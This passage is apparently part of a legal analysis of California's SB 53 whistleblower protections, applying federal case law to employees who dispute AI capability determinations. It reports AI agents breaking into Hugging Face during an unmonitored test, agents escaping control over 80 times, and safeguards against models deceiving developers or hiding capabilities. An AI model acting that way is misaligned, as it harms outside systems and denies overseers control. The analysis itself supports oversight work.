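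Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He defended the change, arguing that if the bill protected too many people, more of them might "take advantage of this in an unfair way to the companies". LawAI sees a further advantage in the restriction, because people responsible for managing these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

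Critics thought the amendments narrowed whistleblower protections too much. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrowing a threat to transparency in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft partly for its whistleblower provisions, had wanted those provisions to be "fairly broad and fairly standard". An expert group convened by Newsom had also recommended in June 2025 protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

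Concern about trade secrets is a better reason to limit who may receive reports than to limit who may make them. Covering more employees would not have let staff publish secrets, because SB 53 protects only reports to authorities and people inside the company. Some risk of leaks would remain, since more people could send sensitive material to government agencies. But every employee can already do that when reporting a violation under section 1102.5, so limiting who may report under SB 53 mainly deters warnings about dangers that involve no violation.

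It is unclear who wrote the September amendments. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. His staff acknowledged discussions with TechNet, an industry group, and said Anthropic had given "technical assistance". In November 2025 Wiener had no plans to revise the law.

### The law's first year

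By early December 2026, no lawsuit under section 1107.1 was publicly known, and the Attorney General had issued no known guidance on who is a covered employee. The lack of known lawsuits is weak evidence that developers have not retaliated, since disputes may go to arbitration or end in private settlements.

California passed many other AI laws in 2026. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, highlights two that create a state-recognised system for independent AI audits. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) prominently features workplace measures, including a ban on employers relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Neither document lists a change to SB 53's whistleblower sections among its main points.

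Each year from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and must omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a developer's trade secrets. It does not have to cover reports that stay inside a company or those that other employees make under section 1102.5, so a low number of disclosures in the first report would be as hard to interpret as a low count from a company's own channel.

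## Reporting a danger: when a disputed capability counts as specific and substantial

An employee can report a danger under SB 53 without alleging that anyone broke a rule, so the danger route looks like the natural one for a dispute about what a model can do. But section 1107.1, as reproduced on FindLaw, sets four conditions:

1. the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report;
2. the developer's activities pose a danger to public health or safety;
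3. the danger is "specific and substantial"; and
4. the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

Capability thresholds are not among the criteria for protection, so an employee could be right that a model has crossed one and still lack protection because the danger is too small or too vague.

No known court decision interprets "specific and substantial" in SB 53, but the federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses very similar wording. It forbids agencies to retaliate against government employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Department of Energy (2025) explained in a whistleblower case that its rules also protect employees of its private contractors who report such a danger.

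Federal decisions can guide a California court on SB 53, but they do not bind it. In *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Community College District* (2012), a state appeals court found California's whistleblower laws similar enough to the federal Act in language and purpose for judges to use federal cases as a guide. But that case concerned older statutes, and a court might give weight to SB 53's differences, especially its requirement of a catastrophic risk.

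### Reasonable cause to believe

Federal courts judge whether an employee's belief is reasonable using a test from *Lachance v. White*, a 1999 decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most federal whistleblower cases. The belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. Congress has since written the test into the Act (text on GovInfo).

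John White ran education programmes at an air force base in Nevada and criticised new quality standards for the colleges that taught there. The Air Force then moved him to another job. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such disputes before the courts do, held that his belief about the standards was reasonable because he knew the subject and colleagues in similar positions agreed with him. The Federal Circuit ruled that these facts could be relevant but that the Board also had to examine the standards themselves, according to *White v. Lachance*, a Department of Justice brief to the US Supreme Court.

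If California courts follow this approach, the evaluator in the worked example cannot rely on half the testing team sharing the worry. The evaluator would need to show the trial data, the interval from 1.2 to 2.4, and the reasons to think the result understates the danger.

The test helps employees who see only part of the evidence. When White's case returned to the Federal Circuit, the court held in *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004) that an agency cannot defeat a claim with information the employee could not reasonably have obtained at the time. It also treated reports written after the disclosure as irrelevant, except where they reflected information already available to White. If management had a larger, secret trial with a ratio of 1.3, the evaluator's belief could still be reasonable. The company would have a much stronger defense if that trial was in a risk report the evaluator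 had received but not read.

Expertise also counts in the employee's favour. In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit relied partly on a police chief's knowledge of public safety in finding her belief reasonable. An employee who designs biology trials should benefit in the same way, although a court might be less forgiving if that employee made an elementary statistical mistake.

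California law protects employees who mistakenly report that their employer broke the law, provided their belief was objectively reasonable. Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, describes *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, an appeals court decision of 15 December 2025. An employee had accused his company of violating the Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The Act covers only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, so he was mistaken. A jury found for him on three claims and awarded $172,428, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. The trial judge overturned the whistleblower verdict, but the appeals court applied the reasonable-belief standard and reversed that ruling.

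Even under *Contreras*, an evaluator who sees only a 15% chance that the true ratio has reached 2.0 would find it hard to claim reasonable cause to believe that the model has crossed the threshold. The evaluator can more easily claim reasonable cause to believe that releasing the model is dangerous, since an activity can be dangerous even when harm is unlikely. A report under SB 53 should therefore describe the danger and use the disputed ratio as evidence for it.

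### Telling the company what it already knows

Management usually has the same test results as the employee who disputes them. If "disclosing" meant revealing something new, most internal dissent over thresholds would go unprotected.

The California Supreme Court rejected that reading of section 1102.5 in a case about a nightclub worker who complained to her employer about unpaid wages. The employer fired her and threatened to report her to immigration authorities. Morgan Lewis' *California Supreme Court Expands Scope of Whistleblower Protections* (2023) reports that the court ruled unanimously that a disclosure is protected even if the recipient already knows of the misconduct. Venable's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Employee Whistleblower Protections* (2023) explains that the ruling covers reports to an employer as well as to an agency. SB 53 also uses the word "disclosing" and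 is part of the same code, so a court would probably read it the same way. The federal Act also covers information that someone has already disclosed.

A company might instead argue that the evaluator was only doing their job. Section 1102.5 expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's normal duties. The Ninth Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, applied that rule to a worker who had discussed possible violations of environmental law with a government official. Section 1107.1 has no such wording, and a company could argue that the Legislature left it out deliberately.

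That argument is weak because SB 53 reserves the danger route for people whose job is to assess, manage or address certain risks. An exception for reports made as part of normal duties would remove protection from the employees the section covers. The federal Act demands more only of employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing, which is different from testing a model's biological knowledge.

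### Capability and danger

A developer can argue that a capability is not a danger while safeguards work. Section 1107.1 concerns the danger that the developer's *activities* pose, and a model that could help a novice build a weapon poses little danger if its filters reliably block that help. Safety frameworks make the same distinction, so OpenAI may release a model at its High level once it has adequate safeguards.

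The employee can reply that companies set thresholds to mark where existing safeguards are no longer enough. If a company wrongly decides that a model has not crossed one, it may never add the safeguards its own framework calls for, leaving the public exposed to the capability without that protection.

The strength of this reply depends on what the determination changes. When Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, the model already had the level of security that crossing it would have required, so a mistake would have added little danger. In the worked example, the evaluator should find out which protections the company would have added at a ratio of 2.0 and name the missing ones in the report.

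An employee can report a danger before a model is released, because the definition of catastrophic risk also covers developing and storing a model. A model can pose a danger while it is still inside the company, for instance if weak security would let someone steal it.

### What federal courts count as specific and substantial

Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post in 2003 that her force had too little money and too few officers to protect the public. Her agency removed her, and the Merit Systems Protection Board refused her whistleblower protection because it saw the matter as a policy question on which reasonable people might disagree.

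In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the court held that the Board had used the wrong test and named three factors for deciding whether a danger qualifies:

- **Likelihood.** The Act should not protect a warning about harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions".
- **Timing.** Harm in the immediate or near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
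- **Nature of the harm.** The potential consequences determine whether the danger is substantial, while likelihood and timing affect whether it is specific.

The judges also drew on two examples from a 1978 Senate report. The Act would not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was doing too little for the environment, but it would protect a nuclear engineer who reported an inadequate cooling system in a reactor. Jacob Coxon's public warning that AI could cause human extinction is closer to the employee's complaint, while a report that a named model will go on sale next month with filters that testers have already defeated is closer to the engineer's.

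Two years later the Federal Circuit applied the factors to Chambers's statements. She had told the newspaper that a parkway often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, and that traffic accidents there had increased. The court held that the Act protected this statement because she had identified a cause, a serious consequence and harm that had already happened. It did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more for the following year. She argued that the lack of money had caused the shortage of officers, but the court found no specific danger in the budget figure itself. A ratio of 1.67, or even 2.4, has the same weakness if the employee reports it without explaining who could use the model and what they could do with it.

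Some of the earlier cases the court listed are closer to a dispute over testing. A designer of body armour complained that mines in the field were far more powerful than those the Army had asked him to design for, and the Board protected his complaint. An evaluator who reports weak elicitation makes a similar point, that the company has prepared for weaker adversaries than its model will face. In another case, a nuclear transport employee objected to giving responsibility for safety to people without suitable training, and her allegations were detailed enough for the case to proceed.

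The harm in such cases does not have to be enormous. When an employee linked specific security gaps to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened hospital staff, the Merit Systems Protection Board found the possible injury to staff serious enough. SB 53 is much stricter because it also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk.

The federal factors also fit SB 53 awkwardly on how likely the harm must be. According to the 2010 decision, employees who succeeded had reported either past harm or detailed circumstances that made harm likely. If a California court required a mass-casualty attack to be likely, hardly any report would qualify in time to prevent one. An employee could argue that the Legislature cannot have required probable harm, because it tied the danger to a "foreseeable and material *risk*". The developer could answer that "specific and substantial danger"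 must add something to "catastrophic risk", since otherwise the Legislature would have protected reports of catastrophic risks.

A court could accept both arguments by requiring the employee to point to a particular model, a known gap in its protection and a reason to expect trouble soon. The employee would not have to show that an attack was more likely than not.

### Disagreements about policy

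Developers are likely to describe a threshold dispute as a difference of professional opinion. Federal law is strict about such differences when an employee alleges gross mismanagement, a separate category in the Act. In White's case, decided in 2004, the Federal Circuit held that a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate whether it was a mistake. White lost. He knew of complaints from 13 institutions, but at least 50 took part in the programme, and his lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about it.

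The evaluator would lose under that test too, because management can reasonably defend its reading of the trial. But the court in *Chambers* held in 2008 that the test does not apply to reports of danger. Although Chambers had disagreed with a policy, she could still have disclosed a danger that resulted from it. One judge dissented in part, reasoning that the Board had already considered the danger adequately. The current text of the Act supports the majority's view. It excludes communications about lawful, discretionary policy decisions unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal a violation, gross mismanagement, a substantial and specific danger or certain other abuses.

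California courts also seem unwilling to deny whistleblower protection merely because an issue is debatable. Proskauer's *Mize-Kurzman v. Marin Cmty. Coll. Dist* (2012) reports that the appeals court found it wrong to tell jurors that "debatable differences of opinion concerning policy matters" are never protected. A developer therefore cannot defeat a claim under SB 53 just by finding experts who agree with its determination, although their opinions may be relevant to whether the employee's belief was reasonable.

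SB 53 has no category for gross mismanagement, so an employee who can show that a company made its determination carelessly, but not that anything dangerous followed, has nothing to report under the law's danger provision.

### The catastrophic-risk requirement

Several parts of the definition of catastrophic risk in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* would be a problem for the evaluator. For biology, the model must provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. The company's threshold is a ratio between the scores of two groups of novices, so it measures how much the model helps, not whether its help is as good as an expert's. Results from a third group, advised by a human expert, would be better evidence. If that group scored 52%, the model group's 50% would suggest that the model's help was nearly as good as the expert's, even though the ratio of 1.67 is below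 the threshold.

SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The company could say that its model only repeats what is on the internet. The evaluator has a good reply, because the comparison group in the trial had the internet and scored 20 points lower. The company might still argue that its model merely finds public information faster, but the evaluator could answer that the exclusion covers information, while novices may benefit most from help applying it and correcting their mistakes.

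The scale of the harm is harder to establish. LawAI worries that the requirement is so hard to calculate that it will discourage potential whistleblowers, and notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. The definition requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, so a risk of 49 deaths and two serious injuries would meet it, but a risk of exactly 50 deaths alone would not. *Contreras* may also help an employee who reasonably overestimates the harm, though it would be less useful to one who knew that the expected harm was below the minimum.

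All the harm must come from a single incident. As LawAI notes, hundreds of deaths might not count if a model caused them at different times and through separate channels. This requirement is less of an obstacle to reporting biological weapons risks than most others, since one release could injure many people. It is a greater obstacle for an employee who expects a model to assist in many small poisonings.

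It is also an obstacle for most of the recorded disagreements at Anthropic, which concern the pace of AI research. Faster research is not one of the listed kinds of harm. An employee who thinks the company's pace of research has at least doubled would have to explain how this could lead to a catastrophe of a listed kind, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and kills people.

### From a 15% chance to a risk of mass harm

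A rough calculation shows how far the evaluator's result is from a catastrophic risk. All the figures except the 15% are invented, and the real ones could be very different. Suppose that the company releases the model and that, over the next year:

- ten people with basic scientific training seriously try to use it to make a biological weapon;
- each has a 20% chance of getting past the filters; and
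- if the true ratio is above 2.0, each person who gets past them has a 1% chance of harming more than 50 people in one attack.

Each attempt then has a 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 chance of causing mass harm. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. Multiplying this by the 15% chance that the true ratio is above 2.0 gives 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 340. The table compares this result with those from lower and higher assumptions.

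| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the true ratio is above 2.0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Serious attempts in a year | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of getting past the filters | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of mass harm after that | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| **Chance of mass harm in a year** | **0.003%** | **0.3%** | **8%** |

The highest result is more than 2,500 times the lowest, although all three use the evaluator's 15% probability that the ratio is above 2.0. Proof that it was above 2.0 would raise that probability to 100%, which would multiply each result by less than seven. Most of the uncertainty is about attackers and filters, which a biology evaluator may know little about.

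The calculation also leaves out any harm from a model whose true ratio is 2.0 or less. If attackers had half the chance of success in that case, the middle estimate would rise from 0.3% to 1.1%. Most of the risk would then come from the possibility that management is right that the model has not crossed the threshold, because that possibility is much more likely and a ratio of 1.9 does not make a model safe. The evaluator may therefore have a better case that the model is dangerous than that it has crossed the threshold.

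A developer could dispute that the risk is "foreseeable and material." The general kind of harm is foreseeable, since the developer wrote a threshold for it, but the developer could call the number of attackers and their chance of success guesswork. If a court agreed, it might compare the report with the "speculative or improbable conditions" in *Chambers*.

Materiality is more uncertain because SB 53 sets no minimum probability. A court might dismiss a yearly risk of 0.3% as too small, or it might find the same risk material because so many people could die. It could also find that the model's contribution was not material if the attackers would probably have succeeded without it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the risk is material. That doesn't require proof of every number, but a guess without evidence would be a poor basis for the belief.

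### Three of the evaluator's objections

Objection (a), about weak elicitation, can change the estimate of danger. If the model group would have scored 60% without refusals, the best estimate of the ratio would be 2.0, and the chance that the true ratio is above 2.0 would rise from 15% to about 50%. Under the middle assumptions, and counting harm below the threshold, the yearly risk would rise from 1.1% to 1.5%. This increase is modest, but the evaluator would also be describing a specific defect, as the body armour designer did. A few test runs showing what the model does when it does not refuse would make the report much stronger. Without them, a company could say that the evaluator was speculating about a trial that nobody had run.

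The objection about wording, (b), is the weakest on this route. Whether management should have compared 1.67 or 2.4 with the threshold does not change what the model can do, so the estimate stays at 1.1%. The objection fails because misreading a company document does not in itself endanger anyone, so courts need not reject it for being debatable. The evaluator could improve the report by adding that the misreading led the company to leave out particular safeguards.

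The objection about safeguards, (e), is usually the strongest. If the evaluator shows that attackers can get past the filters 80% of the time, not 20%, the yearly risk rises from 1.1% to 4.5%, even though the capability result stays the same. An easily bypassed filter also resembles the reactor's inadequate cooling system, because each is an identifiable fault in a particular protection. The evaluator would still have to show that what the filter is meant to block could contribute to harm on the scale SB 53 requires.

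### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of an unreleased model. The relevant monitoring was not running, and OpenAI's chief scientist later said the company had underestimated the model. Suppose a covered employee had warned a superior beforehand that the tests understated the model's hacking ability.

In deciding whether the employee had reasonable cause, a court following the federal approach would consider what the employee knew or could readily have learned before July. The break-in alone would not show reasonable cause. Earlier test results that surprised the testers would help the employee's case. The chief scientist's later admission would matter only if it reflected information available at the time. It would not matter that the model was unreleased, because testing it was part of its development.

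Warning only that the company was underestimating the model would probably have been too general. Warning that the next test would run without monitoring, and that the model might be able to reach outside systems, would have been far more specific, because the employee would have identified the activity, the missing protection and roughly when harm might occur.

The break-in also resembles two of the listed harms: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. LawAI reads SB 53 as excluding cyberattacks that a human directs, and OpenAI could have argued that its staff directed this one as part of the test. But allowing a model to attack a test target does not amount to directing it to attack another company, and without monitoring, OpenAI would have had difficulty claiming meaningful oversight.

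The main difficulty would have been the size of the harm. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the test created a material risk of harm on the scale SB 53 requires, and a break-in at one company does not obviously pose that risk. The employee might have argued that an intruder could tamper with models that many organisations download from Hugging Face, but would have needed some evidence that the agents could do this and that the damage could reach that scale.

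Even a billion dollars in damage might not have been enough on its own. It would meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but section 1107.1 also requires a danger to "public health or safety", and a court might not count a purely financial loss as one. The employee could argue that the Legislature probably wouldn't have included property damage in the definition if nobody could report it. The developer could respond that the definition has other uses, such as determining which incidents count as critical and therefore which employees have protection.

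The detailed warning might therefore have met every condition except scale. On the same evidence, an employee who predicted only a break-in at one company would have had a weaker claim than one who reasonably feared a much larger attack, even though the first employee's prediction would have been more accurate.

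## Reporting a violation: when a wrong determination breaks the law

An employee who reports that a developer broke SB 53's transparency rules needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did, and does not have to estimate how many people a model might kill. Section 1102.5 extends this protection to staff who are not covered employees. The Attorney General can also enforce the rules when a developer breaks them. But a developer can be wrong about a threshold without breaking any rule, and LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene over a danger when nobody has broken the law.

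### Duties that a determination can touch

Four duties in the transparency chapter bear on threshold disputes. In the wording of the California Legislature:

- A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds.
- When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under the framework and "the results of those assessments". It must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to meet the framework's requirements.
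- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must summarise for the Office of Emergency Services any assessment it has made of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of its models.
- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

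A false statement is exempt from the ban if it was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". It must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless statement can still be a violation.

This exception covers only statements. A company that skips a test its framework requires has failed to comply, even if it meant well. Good intentions might still reduce the penalty, which, according to the text in AGORA, depends on the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, so an employee can report a violation but cannot bring the case.

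### Whether a mistaken judgment is a breach

A developer accused of getting a threshold determination wrong could argue as follows:

1. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework.
2. If the framework leaves a decision to management's judgment, the company follows it even when that judgment is mistaken.
3. A mistaken determination is therefore not in itself a violation.

SB 53 has required large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks since January. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, which is true of its contents but no longer of compliance. The law does not prescribe where a company sets its thresholds or how sure it must be that a model is below them. Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach as trusting companies to design their own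 risk management while government bodies verify their claims.

An employee still has to identify which document the law makes binding. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A breach of that policy therefore violates the duty to follow the framework published under SB 53 only if the framework includes the policy or makes the same promise.

SB 53 also sets a minimum for what a framework must contain by defining it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A single sentence leaving the decision to management would be unlikely to qualify, especially since courts must interpret the statute liberally. But a company could probably meet the definition by describing its tests in detail and reserving the final decision for its executives.

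The second premise is less secure, because some promises seem to depend on what a model can do rather than on what management believes. According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework provides that when a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. If "reaches" refers to the model's actual capability, a company that wrongly places the model below Critical and continues development has broken its promise, even if the mistake was sincere.

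OpenAI could reply that its framework also specifies who decides, so a model reaches Critical only when the company determines that it has. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise a company could not know at the time whether it was complying. But it would let a company postpone the duty to stop by postponing the determination.

A framework can also set conditions on how a judgment is made. OpenAI promises a holistic judgment based on all available evidence. If its decision-makers refused to look at a relevant trial, an employee could report that they had not made the judgment the framework requires, without having to show that the trial should have changed their minds. The complaint would be much weaker if they had read the trial and given it little weight.

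Even if both premises hold, the conclusion covers only the determination, not what the company says about it. A published determination is usually a statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The exception protects the company if it made a reasonable mistake, but publishing a statement with no reasonable basis may be a violation. An employee who can show only that a determination was careless therefore has nothing to report under the danger route, but may be able to report a violation once the company has published the determination.

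Such a report is harder to make when the company has worded its statement carefully. The statement "We believe the model has not crossed the threshold, though this is uncertain" is true if the company believes it and is uncertain. It could still mislead readers if it implied that the company had evidence it did not have.

### Precise, discretionary and ambiguous wording

The same facts can breach one framework but not another. The clauses below are invented for the biology trial in the worked example.

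| What the evaluator can show | Text that makes it a breach | Text that probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model refused some questions | "We will test a version of the model that does not refuse." | "We will make a significant effort to elicit the model's capabilities." |
| The 95% interval for the ratio runs up to 2.4 | "The upper end of the interval must be below 2.0." | "We will discuss whether we believe the model significantly helps novices." |
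| No outside biologist saw the trial | "An outside biologist will review the trial before release." | "We will seek outside advice where we consider it useful." |

Anthropic's policy now allows more discretion over the determination itself. The October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and the evaluator could argue that a trial whose interval runs up to 2.4 does not establish this. Version 3.4 requires management to discuss its belief, which it could do by presenting the ratio of 1.67 and giving its reasons.

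Anthropic's current policy is still precise about procedure, including how often the company must publish a Risk Report. If these rules are part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, a violation would be easier to prove when a report is late than when it is badly reasoned.

Departing from a precise rule is a breach only if the rule is in a binding framework. Anthropic, for example, used numerical criteria for its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.5 but none for the next one, on Opus 4.6. Dropping the criteria would be a breach only if the framework had required them.

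Making frameworks enforceable gives companies a reason to write them loosely. Companies can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish any materially modified version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group The Midas Project, described the law's requirements as adopting a plan of one's choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it". Having to justify changes puts some pressure on a company that wants to remove a strict test, but no one has to approve the justification.

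Ambiguous wording is different from discretionary wording. A discretionary clause lets the company decide, while an ambiguous one may impose a firm duty whose meaning people dispute. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks became an example after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As Nolan describes it, a model can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

- by independently finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems; or
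- by devising and carrying out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI's internal model appeared to have met the criteria. Johnston agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which might require a more serious exploit than those used against Hugging Face, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. His doubt seems to affect only the first way of meeting the threshold. For the second, people could still disagree about whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether the strategy was new.

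OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold. In September it concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, but it had gathered more evidence by then, so this does not establish that it should have reached the same conclusion about the models in July.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project had already accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group alleged OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards required by the Preparedness Framework.

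OpenAI and the Midas Project did not disagree about the cyber threshold. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, its first launch at that level, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. It had also taken some precautions, which Fortune (2026) lists as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement against misuse. The Midas Project's complaint was about separate safeguards against *misalignment*, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

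OpenAI replied that, in its reading, the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

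The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Calvin found the text unambiguous and suggested that OpenAI should have admitted the lapse or changed the plan beforehand.

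If the Midas Project's reading is right, the alleged breach is fairly easy to check, because OpenAI had treated the model as High and the only remaining question is whether the misalignment safeguards were in place. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the company could say it followed its framework by making a considered judgment, even if that judgment was wrong.

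OpenAI's system card is weak evidence of what the clause required, even though OpenAI presumably knows best what it meant. The company wrote the card when it was about to release the model and had an interest in the narrower reading. SB 53 also requires companies to publish their frameworks so that outsiders can see their commitments, which is a reason to give weight to how an informed reader would have understood the clause before the release.

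The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Nolan wrote about the allegation again in July and reported no ruling or penalty. By then Johnston had begun to argue that OpenAI's own condition of long-range autonomy appeared to be met, because the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated independently for days. This strengthens the case that later models needed the safeguards, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

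### Broken promises in the Hugging Face case

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) points to a gap in SB 53 that the break-in exposed. The law requires companies to report few incidents that cause no death or injury, but they must follow their frameworks and describe them honestly whether or not anyone is harmed. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to monitor that test, an employee could have reported the lack of monitoring as a violation even though nobody was hurt.

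California later made similar accusations in court. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models and how closely it monitored them. The state still has to prove these allegations.

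According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If so, staff may be an important source of evidence. The number alone does not show that OpenAI neglected its duty to send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. To show that, an employee would need to know of an assessment that the company had left out.

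### The evaluator's objections as violations

#### Misread wording

In the worked example, management compared 1.67 with the threshold of 2.0, and the evaluator would have used 2.4. Management followed the framework if it says that a model crosses the threshold "when the ratio of the mean scores is at least 2.0", but broke it if it requires the company to "rule out a ratio of 2.0". A framework that gives only the number can be read either way, and a court might well accept management's reading.

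The company may also have appointed someone to interpret the text, as Anthropic has with its Responsible Scaling Officer. It could then argue that the framework means what the officer says it means. This argument is plausible where the text leaves a question open, but much less so where the officer's reading contradicts the text, since a company could otherwise escape almost any promise by reinterpreting it.

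#### A skipped trial

The evaluator's strongest claim is that the company did not run the second trial, because its framework made a definite promise to do so. The claim does not depend on whether the trial would have produced a ratio of 1.3 or 3.0, although the result might affect the penalty.

If the company also announced that it had completed every required test, it made a false statement about its compliance. The exception might protect that statement if the people responsible for it had checked the records and reasonably believed them, but it would not excuse the failure to run the trial. The company's best defence would be that the framework allowed exceptions to its testing requirements, or that the company had changed the framework before making the determination.

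#### Omitted evidence

Whether the company had to mention the pilot study depends partly on why it ran the study. The release summary covers assessments conducted under the framework, and management could say that the pilot was only a rehearsal of the method. But the ban on misleading statements applies regardless of the pilot's purpose if leaving it out gave readers a materially wrong impression of the risk.

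Suppose that the pilot had ten people in each group, who scored 60% with the model and 26% without it, a ratio of 2.3. If the pilot used the same methods as the main trial, the evaluator can combine the two:

- With the model, the average is (20 × 50 + 10 × 60) / 30 = 53.3%.
- Without it, the average is (20 × 30 + 10 × 26) / 30 = 28.7%.
- The combined ratio is 53.3 / 28.7 = 1.86.

With the same spread of scores as before, the chance that the true ratio is above 2.0 rises from about 15% to about 30%. Management could still conclude that the model is probably below the threshold, but a reader who saw only the main trial would think this conclusion about half as likely to be wrong as it is. The omission therefore looks material. It would look more reasonable if the pilot had used easier questions or a different version of the model.

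Omitting the interval is less serious if the report gives the group sizes and the spread of scores, because readers can then calculate it themselves. The company may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. When a report leaves out a pilot study without mentioning it, readers get no such explanation.

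Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how hard a real case could be to prove. An employee could argue that the public version was misleading because it left out the company's written doubt about its "less than two" figure, but Anthropic could answer that its central estimate was below two. The employee would also have to connect the pace of research to one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, or show that the statement misrepresented the company's compliance with its framework.

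If the company in the worked example used its model only internally, the public would receive no release summary. The company would still have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. These summaries are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders could not compare them with the trial. The evaluator could make that comparison if given the summaries, but might never see them.

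### How far reasonable cause helps

The evaluator does not have to prove any of these violations to be protected from retaliation. The rule in *Contreras*, which protects reasonable mistakes about the law, should also cover such mistakes about what a framework requires, because SB 53 makes following the framework a legal duty.

Ambiguous wording can therefore protect the employee even when it saves the company from a penalty. Suppose an OpenAI employee had reported the missing misalignment safeguards in February. OpenAI's admission that the clause was ambiguous would be good evidence that the employee's reading was reasonable, as would an outside lawyer's identical reading. A court could accept OpenAI's interpretation and still find that punishing the employee was illegal.

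A discretionary clause makes it much harder for an employee to report a violation. If a determination under the framework depends only on what management believes, an evaluator may have excellent reasons to think management is wrong but no reason to think it broke a rule. To use the violation route, the evaluator would need more, such as evidence that management ignored the pilot study or that the published conclusion had no reasonable basis.

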